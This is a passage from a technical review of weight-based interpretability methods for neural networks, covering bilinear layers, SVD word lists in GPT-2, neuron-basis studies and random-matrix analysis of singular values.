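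Elhage and colleagues extend this to pairs of layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the exact direct connection between them. They call these products virtual weights. They ignore layer normalisation, which rescales the vector entering each layer by an amount that depends on the input.

Exact products can still mislead when read one at a time. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They left out normalisation and replaced the MLP with a sparser approximation whose units are easier to interpret. One of these units responds mainly to line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches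 the unit through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel (a straight-line fit has a slope of −0.993). The remainder is never more than about 30 per cent of what is needed to activate the unit. Unlike the cancellation in the boundary detector's product, this one does occur in the network, but it can't be seen by looking at one route alone.

The team also ranked all the virtual weights by their effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only about 0.01. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more, whatever share was removed. A virtual weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance, even when the product is exact.

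### Bilinear layers

MLP layers normally have a non-linear step between their two weight matrices, so the product of the matrices does not exactly describe what the layer computes. An alternative is to change the layer so that its weights can be combined. Many current models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through a non-linear function. A bilinear layer omits that function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) showed how to decompose such layers in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*.

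If w and v are the directions that a hidden neuron reads, its value is:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

Each entry of the matrix wvᵀ gives the strength of the interaction between a pair of inputs. Swapping w and v leaves the neuron's value unchanged, so the researchers replace the matrix with its symmetric version, ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ). Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of hidden neurons, so it too has one symmetric matrix. Stacking the matrices for all outputs gives a third-order tensor that describes the layer completely, with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs.

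To study one output direction u, such as the score for the digit 5, the researchers add up the matrices in the proportions given by u. The result is a single symmetric matrix Q, which they split by eigendecomposition:

Q = λ₁e₁e₁ᵀ + λ₂e₂e₂ᵀ + …

output along u = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The eigenvectors e are perpendicular and have length one. For a symmetric matrix, this is almost the same as SVD, since the singular values are the eigenvalues λ without their signs. Unlike in SVD, each projection is squared, so a pattern and its exact opposite have the same effect. A bilinear layer can't compute an absolute value exactly, but it can compute x², for which Q is the number 1. Q shows the response to both signs, which vanished from the expanded weights of the ReLU network.

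A layer that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, makes a useful second example. Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the formula gives:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The decomposition is exact, but neither eigenvector corresponds to a single input.

### Tests on digits and language

Pearce and colleagues first trained networks with one bilinear layer to read handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors picked out the top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two picked out the bottom part. The strongest eigenvectors for the same digit in different training runs had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit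 lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent.

They also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to output "true" if an image resembled a certain picture of a 1 or the same picture with black and white swapped. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, 0.19, while the next largest in size was −0.04. The leading eigenvector was enough for the task and computed the required similarity. But the method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so the researchers had to train a bilinear one.

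Their most direct evidence that the network relies on the eigenvectors comes from adversarial masks, patterns that make the classifier mistake an image for a chosen digit. They computed the masks from the eigenvectors without running the network. Adding a mask to the images reduced accuracy much more than adding a random rearrangement of the same mask.

When no output directions are known in advance, one can flatten the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then apply SVD. On the digit network, the leading output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, chiefly 5. The researchers did not find this more interpretable than analysing each digit separately.

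For language, they trained a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories and took output directions from a sparse autoencoder. One direction, which they say they cherry-picked, responds to negations such as "not" and raises the scores of positive words like "good" and "safe". It is active only when the input contains both a negation and a negative sentiment, much like the product x₁x₂. It also has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). Activity computed from just the two corresponding eigenvectors correlated with the direction's true activity at 0.66, or 0.76 when the direction was active.

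Across this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the direction was active. With two eigenvectors, most directions exceeded 0.75. But these figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. In a separate test on the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Low rank therefore depends partly on which output directions the researchers choose, not only on the weights.

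### Costs and remaining limits

Bilinear layers can perform almost as well as the usual ones. In a comparison of small story models trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated layer. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. However, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers sometimes lag behind SwiGLU in performance and data efficiency, and proposes a different activation function to close the gap while preserving the structure of the weights.

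Most deployed language models still use gated layers with a non-linear function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that these layers have no equivalent tensor, and says that getting a bilinear layer means training a model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had found a possible shortcut. They gradually removed the non-linear function from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, during further training on 400 million tokens. The converted model ended with a loss of 2.217, against 2.168 for a copy that kept the function. Even if longer training closes that gap, the decomposition describes the converted model, not the original.

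Stacking bilinear layers also makes the combined tensor much larger. When one bilinear layer feeds into another, the outputs depend on products of four input values, so the combined tensor has five indices, four for the input and one for the output. With vectors of 512 numbers, one layer's tensor has about 134 million entries and the combined one about 35 trillion. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) avoids writing out the full tensor by representing a stack of bilinear layers as a tree of small tensors. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses a similar tree for transformers whose attention is also bilinear.

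Pearce and colleagues acknowledge two limits that apply even to a single layer. First, the method usually needs meaningful output directions to start from. In deep models these come from autoencoders trained on data, so the analysis depends on data as well as weights. Second, an eigenvector may represent more than one feature. They expect this problem to be worst when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular even if the underlying features are not.

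## Reading GPT-2's singular vectors as lists of words

In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) applied SVD directly to the weights of GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. They didn't need to train or convert a model first, as Pearce and colleagues did to factor MLP layers exactly. They factored one matrix at a time, either the OV matrix of an attention head or one of the two matrices in an MLP layer, and turned each singular vector into a list of words. In the later layers, most of the vectors with the largest singular values gave lists with a clear theme, such as fire, newspapers or politics.

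### From a vector to a list of words

A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, the unembedding matrix can also turn vectors from the middle of the model into token scores. Researchers already used this method, called the "logit lens", on activations, and Millidge and Black applied it to singular vectors.

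Suppose a layer's weights include a singular direction with input direction v, output direction u and singular value σ. Given a residual vector x, it writes σ(v·x)u. If e is the unembedding row of some token, this changes the token's score by

σ(v·x)(e·u)

if we ignore later layers and the final normalisation. (In an attention head, the source token's share of attention multiplies this too.) Only e·u differs from token to token. Sorting the vocabulary by e·u therefore puts the words that the direction promotes when v·x is positive at the top, and those it promotes when v·x is negative at the bottom. The researcher never has to run the model.

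The reasoning is weaker for input directions. The first matrix of an MLP reads from the residual stream but writes to the neurons, so only its input directions have the right number of dimensions for the unembedding matrix. The list shows which tokens have vectors close to the direction the layer reads. It is a guess at what the layer responds to and doesn't show what the layer does next.

### Themes in attention heads

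GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and every OV matrix has rank 64. Four heads in layer 22 show the kinds of lists that Millidge and Black found:

| Head | Overall theme | Themes of individual directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reading, writing and media | Writing (2nd), recordings (3rd and 4th), journals and newspapers (5th and 6th), social media (7th) |
| 15 | Organisations and groups | Playing (2nd), musicians, theatre and film-makers (3rd), organisations and teams (5th) |
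| 8 | Places | Countries and cities, but also computer operating systems |
| 3 | None | Cold, rain, hunting, killings and the undead, dogs and other animals |

Head 2 in the same layer is much less tidy. Some of its directions concern punctuation, and the researchers could find no theme in others.

The first direction of a head is usually the least informative, with the most frequent tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. In head 3 the rare tokens were at the top, and a reader spotted the odd fragment "GoldMagikarp" among them.

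For the other directions, both ends of the list can have a theme, and sometimes the two themes are opposites. Head 3 has a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. Millidge and Black suggest that opposites can share a direction with little harm because text seldom involves both at once. They had not tested whether the residual stream itself represents fire and ice as opposites. The pair resembles the single contrast SVD would have found between high- and low-frequency neurons in InceptionV1. One reader of the post recommended trying NMF on GPT-2 as well, although NMF's sign constraint doesn't suit a residual stream.

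MLP matrices also gave themed lists, but the themes within a layer were less closely related. An attention head often had one broad subject, such as law in layer 19, head 5, which had separate directions for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. An MLP layer mixed politics, online business and many other subjects. Millidge and Black attribute this difference to each layer having only one MLP, which must cover all the subjects that many heads can divide among themselves.

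### Counting the readable directions

To find out how typical these lists were, Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 input directions of the first MLP matrix in every layer of GPT-2 medium. Labelling all 960 directions took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if they judged that roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected lists that clearly had more than one theme, and most of the doubtful cases.

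The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. Within a layer, the first direction was usually uninterpretable, the next few were interpretable most often, and the share then declined. Millidge and Black report that in the later layers about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions are highly interpretable. But GPT-2 medium's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, so an MLP matrix can have 1,024 singular directions, and the top 50 are only about 5 per cent of them. By around the hundredth direction, most of the token lists had no clear theme. Either the weaker directions carry little that a person would recognise, or a list of tokens is the wrong way to describe them.

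Hand labelling doesn't scale to larger models. The researchers estimated that labelling 50 directions in every head of GPT-2 XL would take 330 hours, so they tried using GPT-3 instead. They first asked it what the words in a list had in common, framing the prompt as a verbal aptitude test with worked examples. In a second prompt, they asked whether the proposed answer was right. A direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both steps. They ran this on the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. In all three models, the share of interpretable directions rose from about 40 to 50 per cent in early layers to 80 or 90 per cent in late ones.

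GPT-3 judged the lists unreliably. With too many positive examples in the prompt, it made up themes for meaningless lists, and with too many negative ones, it rejected every list. If one example was about fire, it tended to give other lists that theme too. The checking step reduced these errors but added some of its own, and Millidge and Black acknowledge that the final figures may still be too high. They had no correct answers to check the labels against, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own.

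The hand labels and GPT-3's labels also disagree. In the hand labels, the share of interpretable directions rose and then fell from the first direction to the fortieth, but in GPT-3's labels it was roughly constant at 70 to 80 per cent across the first 30. Millidge and Black call this "a major inconsistency".

An example in the prompt may be part of the cause. It lists very common tokens, including "the", "and", "a" and several punctuation marks, and wrongly gives "most of them are prepositions" as the correct answer. The first singular direction tends to produce lists like this, so the example would lead GPT-3 to accept lists that the human labellers rejected. It doesn't explain why GPT-3 found no decline in later directions, although GPT-3 also stopped ten directions earlier than the human labellers.

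### Would other directions look as good?

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the same method to random Gaussian matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The resulting lists had no themes. This shows that the unembedding matrix doesn't turn every direction into a themed list, so the themes depend at least partly on the trained weights.

However, this test is easy to pass. The singular directions of a Gaussian matrix are equally likely to point in any direction, whereas the vectors of real tokens are unevenly spread. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so some directions line up with a group of words regardless of what any layer does. One reader noticed that the leading principal directions of GPT-2's token vectors are interpretable. A layer whose weights were merely biased towards such directions would do better than the Gaussian control even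 if it didn't handle the themes separately.

A stricter control would draw random directions with the same uneven spread as the token vectors, or as the activations that reach the layer. Another would take the 40 strongest directions of the trained matrix and rotate them at random within the space they span. Rotating a fire direction and a dog direction by 45 degrees, for example, should give a list that mixes fires and dogs. If the rotated directions had clear themes as often as the originals, the themes would come from the space itself, and SVD's choice of axes within it would mean little. In either test, the labeller should judge real and random lists mixed together, without knowing which are which. Millidge and Black report no such comparison for their human labels or for GPT-3's.

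Latent semantic analysis, a much older use of SVD, gives another reason for caution. In this method for searching documents, researchers count how often each word occurs in each document, reduce the weight of common words, and apply SVD to the resulting table. A reader pointed out that this also gives interpretable dimensions, at least after a further rotation. Since a table of word counts doesn't process meaning, themed lists from a weight matrix may show only that the matrix reflects which words occur together in text. Millidge and Black describe many early-layer lists as "association clusters", such as words that are common in sports articles. The reader also allowed that much of what people call semantic processing might instead amount to simple associations of this sort. The need for a rotation is still a problem for anyone who relies on SVD's own axes, which were apparently not the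 most readable ones even for word counts.

Another reader noted that nearly all the non-zero singular values of an OV matrix looked about equal in one of the post's plots, which would make the individual directions unstable. Millidge and Black agreed with the principle but said their plot was misleading. Its logarithmic scale ran past the 64th value, where the values drop almost to zero, and this flattened the differences among the first 64. On a corrected plot, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbours.

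This reply answers the objection that the directions are numerically arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the network uses them one at a time. Millidge and Black concede that their method can't rule out that the network relies on an intermediate direction combining several singular vectors.

### Early layers, QK matrices and incomplete lists

The lists become less coherent towards the start of the model. Around layer 5, most directions of GPT-2 medium had no clear theme. Those that did often concerned grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers, or fragments of words that the tokeniser had split. Early layers may well process these features. But the unembedding matrix is also a poorer guide to what early layers do, because many later layers can still change their output, and the formula for the direct effect leaves those later layers out.

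The method failed altogether on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that these matrices mostly handle syntax rather than meaning. An induction head, for instance, continues a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current one last time, whatever those tokens are, so the directions it uses need not lie near any group of words.

Even a list with a clear theme only partly describes its direction. Millidge and Black built a search tool that turns a user's words into a vector and finds the singular directions most similar to it. When they searched for a direction using its own top tokens, the cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so the vector built from those tokens accounted for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. They didn't know why, and thought a better similarity measure might help. With a threshold of 0.15, the tool still found the fire direction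 from a list of fire-related words, but it also returned directions for ice and rain.

### Deleting one direction

A word list shows which words a direction would promote if it were active. To test whether the model uses a given direction, Millidge and Black deleted single directions, which only requires subtracting the direction's term, σuvᵀ, from the weight matrix. When they recomputed the SVD, all the other directions were still there. The algebra guarantees this for any matrix, so it isn't evidence about GPT-2.

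The effect on the model's output is better evidence. They gave GPT-2 medium a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire" and deleted directions from layer 22, head 3, one at a time. Deleting the fire direction reduced the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting the others did. Deleting the third direction, which they call the ice direction, increased it. Deletion removes both ends of a direction, so the ice direction can't simply be the opposite end of the fire direction. Deleting it would make "fire" more likely if it lowers the score of "fire" whenever it raises that of "ice".

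Deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black think this is because many layers do similar work, so the others make up for the loss. If so, removing a behaviour would require finding and deleting all the relevant directions together, which they had not yet done. When a reader asked what would happen if they deleted every interpretable direction, or every uninterpretable one, they said they hadn't tried it but suspected it would just scramble the network.

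The fire experiment supports the label of one direction, on a prompt chosen to suit it. For the direction to count as a mechanism in Braun and colleagues' sense, removing it would also have to leave the model's output unaffected on inputs unrelated to fire. The post also did not establish that a model relies most on its strongest directions.

### Image models and longer labels

CLIP maps images and captions into one shared space, so output directions in its image encoder can be labelled with any phrase instead of a single token. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applied SVD to the OV matrices in the encoder's last four layers. With 16 heads per layer and rank 64, this gave 4,096 directions. The paper compared each output direction with phrases from ConceptNet, a large public collection of everyday concepts.

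Gentile and colleagues found that listing the phrases closest to a direction, as Millidge and Black did with tokens, gives coherent lists that miss much of the direction's content. If a direction stands for a red apple and the collection has only "red" and "apple", the closest phrase captures only the colour or only the fruit. Their algorithm instead represents the direction as a weighted sum of phrases, using only positive weights. It starts with the closest phrase, works out what part of the direction is still unexplained, and looks for another phrase close to that part, with a bonus for resembling the phrases already chosen. For the strongest direction of one head, it returned "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For another direction, about pairs, it returned "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

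A language model rated each set of phrases for coherence from 1 to 5. The new algorithm balanced coherence with accurate reconstruction of the direction better than the two alternatives did. Its coherence ratings should count for less, however, because the bonus already selects for coherence. A more telling result is that the researchers could replace the last layer's singular vectors with sums of phrases and lose almost no accuracy in classifying images.

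They also deleted directions according to their labels. Waterbirds is a test set that shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, so a model that goes by the background gets them wrong. A language model picked out the directions whose phrases concerned backgrounds, and the team set their singular values to zero. They compared the result with deleting as many singular values at random, and with TextSpan, an earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations:

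| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular values deleted | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads deleted (TextSpan) | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions deleted | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This is much stronger evidence than the fire example. The labels predicted which deletions would help, without any images, and random deletions made the model slightly worse. But deleting whole heads achieved most of the same gain, so finding the right heads mattered more here than dividing them into singular directions.

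Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions related to a task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three sets of photographs. An attempt to suppress violent and sexual content hardly worked. The share of unsafe text queries that retrieved the matching safe image rose from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for a model trained for the purpose.

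Gentile and colleagues also used the method to see what fine-tuning changes. They fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of flowers and applied SVD to the change in weights. The strongest directions of the change had labels like "alpine flowers", while the singular directions of the full matrices hardly changed. This use of word lists is promising because the researcher knows in advance what the change should be about.

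### MLP layers and QK matrices revisited

Two other papers from 2026 return to the parts of language models where Millidge and Black's evidence was weakest. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) treat each singular direction of an MLP matrix as a detector paired with an effector. The input direction detects a pattern, and the output direction carries the resulting effect. They also measure how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. Across the GPT-2 family, the method identified the dominant pathways with orders of magnitude less compute than methods that first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

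They also stress that SVD stays faithful to the original weights, whereas a trained substitute only approximates the model. This is an advantage, but every exact factorisation of a matrix shares it, including a randomly rotated one. Scoring directions by their effect on predictions is more useful, because it can show that the model depends on a direction, not just that the direction's word list looks sensible. A difficulty remains for MLPs because singular directions, like the NMF factors in InceptionV1, do not pass through the activation function intact.

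Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined QK matrices in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. SVD splits the score between a receiving token x and a source token y into a sum of terms λ(q·x)(k·y), where λ is the singular value and q and k are the paired directions. A term raises the score when x matches q and y matches k, or when x matches −q and y matches −k, so each pair of directions can serve two different matches.

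The team looked at the text that activates these directions instead of projecting them onto the vocabulary. A language model automatically wrote a one-sentence explanation of each direction, and a second step tested whether the explanation predicted which passages activate it. They did this for the top three directions of each kind in all 512 heads of Meta's language model Llama 3.2-1B. The test's score, F1, runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing gets 0.143.

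In layer 11, head 25, the second q direction responds to words about festivals and the matching k direction to months and holidays, with scores of 0.96 and 1.00. The head lets a later "pumpkin" attend to an earlier "Halloween" and copies information about Halloween to the "pumpkin" position. When the researchers set this pair's singular value to zero, the attention from "pumpkin" weakened, as expected from the labels. Another q direction in the same head responds to phrases like "from" followed by a place, so a single label for the whole head would be incomplete.

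So QK directions can be interpretable, at least in this model. Millidge and Black failed to interpret them, probably in part because they projected the directions onto the vocabulary, and their SVD may have been fine.

Cho and colleagues do not infer from high scores that the directions are meaningful, because earlier studies obtained plausible explanations for random features with the same kind of method. They argue instead from the deletions and from the central role that singular directions play in the attention formula. They suggest that the many directions that scored zero have abstract functions that a literal description of the text can't capture, but a blend of several features would also score zero. They accept that a singular direction may mix features, or that one feature may be spread over several directions.

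### The case for neurons

Millidge and Black turned to singular directions partly because they had concluded that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis. Others had already projected the output weights of single neurons onto the vocabulary and published some examples with clear themes. After trying the code, Millidge and Black judged that those examples were cherry-picked and that most neurons were polysemantic. However, they did not label a sample of neurons by the rules they used for directions. Late in 2026, researchers at two companies argued that neurons are a good unit of analysis.

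In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported on preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimated that about 90 per cent of these "poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron in one of Cammarata's examples first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the final list of triggers might call the neuron polysemantic. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations.

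It also offers a new explanation for InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed full of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. On this account, a design flaw rather than superposition caused the original mixtures.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an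 easy contrast, but the test does check whether a description predicts when a neuron activates, and the GPT-2 word lists were never tested for prediction.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the silencing test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron is interpretable, an explanation of one prediction may therefore involve a great many of them. inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

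Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, came to a similar view of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They used the Jacobian lens to read the fixed output vector that each neuron writes to the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this lens earlier that year. It averages gradients over many positions in text, so it accounts for what later layers do with a vector, which the unembedding matrix alone does not.

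One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This result doesn't show that each neuron always contributes the same concept, because it counts only what a neuron adds on a single occasion. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons behind a stored fact mostly represent related concepts.

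In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report practical tests in which the output vectors of selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

An MLP's second weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts, with either one part per neuron or one per singular direction. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer but at most 1,024 singular directions, which must be perpendicular. One neuron can be almost inactive while others are active, whereas the activation along a singular direction is a weighted sum over all the neurons. If most neurons have one main function, a typical singular direction combines many of these functions, and its word list may show only what they have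 in common.

An attention head has no neurons between W_V and W_O, only arbitrary inner coordinates. Researchers therefore can't use the new evidence about neurons to find an alternative unit for the OV and QK matrices, and still need some other method of choosing directions to divide up a head.

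## Which singular directions a model uses

Millidge and Black labelled GPT-2's singular directions in order of singular value and stopped after the first few dozen. Later experiments on BERT, Llama and GPT-2 show that this order is often a poor guide to which directions matter to the model. Some of the smallest singular values matter a great deal, and a model can do a task without the information carried by one of its largest.

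The algebra already gives a reason for this. On an input x, a singular direction writes σ(v·x)u. Since u has length one, the average squared change in the layer's output after deleting the direction is

σ² × average of (v·x)²

The singular value alone can't show how much a direction matters, because that also depends on the inputs and on later layers. Suppose one direction has σ = 3, but the inputs x have so little component along its right singular vector v that (v·x)² averages 0.01. Another direction has σ = 0.5 and an average of 4. Deleting the first causes a mean squared change in the output of 0.09, while deleting the second causes a change of 1, about eleven times as much. Later layers may then have little response to one change and amplify the other.

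### The spectrum of random weights

Networks start training with random weights, so researchers can compare trained weights with random ones. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) did this in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* for two transformers, Google's BERT, an older model that encodes text rather than writing it, and Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They published the final version in 2025 as *Small Singular Values Matter*. They infer that training changed little where the singular values of a trained matrix look like those of a random one, and that the model learned something where they differ.

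The prediction for random matrices is the Marchenko-Pastur law of 1967. Take a matrix whose entries are independent draws with mean zero and standard deviation s, and let N be its longer side and n its shorter one. If both are large, nearly all the singular values lie between

ν₋ = s(√N − √n) and ν₊ = s(√N + √n)

and between these limits their density at ν is proportional to √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / ν.

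For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so no singular value is small enough to stand out. If s is 1/√n, the upper limit is 2, so a singular value of 3 is unexpectedly large. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, like the first matrix of a typical MLP, the lower limit is a third of the upper one, so a singular value close to zero would be as unexpected in a random matrix as a very large one.

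Staats and colleagues also tested the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector of length n follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. For each vector, the researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of its entries and the normal one, then compared it with the gaps for simulated random vectors. This test can find learned directions in the middle of the spectrum, or at the bottom of a square matrix's spectrum, where singular values alone don't distinguish them from random ones. But it can miss some learned directions, because their entries can also be normally distributed.

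### Departures at both ends

In both models, the query matrices (W_Q) had many more large outliers than the attention output matrices (W_O). BERT's query and key matrices had singular values above 3, while those of its value and output matrices stayed below 2.5. Staats and colleagues conclude that attention layers learn features mainly in the query and key matrices. However, they attribute the shape of Llama's output spectrum mostly to regularisation, which keeps weights small during training, so a departure from the law need not reflect a learned feature.

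The first MLP matrix in BERT had outlier singular values at both ends of the spectrum. Its singular vectors looked least random at the small end, which someone working down from the largest singular value would reach last. In one of Llama's output matrices, the vectors at both ends also failed the randomness test.

To test whether these directions were related to the data, the researchers ran BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each layer, they computed the activation covariance matrix, which averages the products of every pair of coordinates of the incoming vectors. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the activations. They then found each input singular vector's largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors.

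In the first MLP matrix of BERT's first block, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values, and was much lower for those in between. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, and a random direction's highest overlap with any of 768 perpendicular vectors would be only a little over 0.1. Averages over all the blocks were similar, with high overlap where the singular values fell outside the Marchenko-Pastur limits.

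An overlap of 0.5 is far from a match, because the eigenvector accounts for only a quarter of the singular vector's squared length. The measure also takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, including those along which the activations hardly vary. The directions within each set are perpendicular by construction, so agreement between the sets can't show that either corresponds to features, which may not be perpendicular. The overlap does show that training aligned parts of the weights with the data at both ends of the spectrum.

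### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues then tested how much BERT depends on each part of the spectrum. They fine-tuned it on BoolQ five times with different random seeds, reaching an average accuracy of 73.6 per cent. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, for example the largest tenth in all the query matrices.

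Removing the tenth of directions with the largest singular values did the most damage for every type of matrix, so a researcher who can study only a few directions has some reason to start with those. For the first MLP matrices, though, removing the smallest tenth also caused a large drop in accuracy. That group should have been the safest to remove if only the size of the singular value mattered.

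Testing on a single task is not enough to show that a model doesn't use a direction. In the key matrices, the singular vectors with the smallest singular values also looked non-random. Removing them had no significant effect on BoolQ, but it reduced performance on WiC, a task in which the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds a test that doesn't depend on fine-tuning. In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, zeroing the singular values that depart from the random prediction raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) far more than zeroing values from the bulk. The paper also proposes a linear random-matrix model to explain how vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones. Researchers using sparse attention decomposition, a method for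 tracing signals between attention heads, also found that small singular values are important in GPT-2.

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Mistral-7B, a larger language model. When they zeroed the outliers in its attention matrices, scores on three standard benchmarks fell almost to chance. Zeroing the same number of singular values from the bulk did less, but still noticeable, damage. Across eleven models, they too found the most outliers in the query matrices. However, they matched the number of deleted values but not their size. If most of the outliers were large, deleting them also removed more of the matrix, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being non-random from the effect of being large. The smallest tenth of the singular values in BERT's MLP matrices are better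 evidence on this point because they matter despite being small.

The model also depends on the random-looking bulk. Staats and colleagues found that removing larger portions of it seriously harmed the model. They explain this with a thought experiment in which one weight matrix stays frozen at its random starting values while the rest of the network learns. The later layers adapt to whatever that matrix does, so changing it afterwards breaks the network, although the matrix has learned nothing. A direction can therefore be necessary to a network without having any meaning that a person could find in it. They also trained small image classifiers, one in the usual way and one in a way that keeps the weights close to their starting values. Matrices that had learned robust features withstood the removal of singular values well, while nearly random ones did not.

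### Before and after fine-tuning

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether small singular values matter. In 2022, Hsu and colleagues found that cutting the smallest tenth in each layer of a fine-tuned BERT did as much harm as cutting the second-largest tenth, according to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). In 2023, Sharma and colleagues removed small singular values from language models and saw their performance improve.

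Staats and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning explained the difference, since Hsu's team had fine-tuned the model before removing singular values and Sharma's had not fine-tuned at all. They tried both orders on BERT, this time removing a tenth of the singular values from all the matrices at once, except the embeddings. Removing the smallest tenth barely changed accuracy when they fine-tuned afterwards, but lowered it significantly when they had fine-tuned first. *Small Singular Values Matter*, the final version of their paper, reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning.

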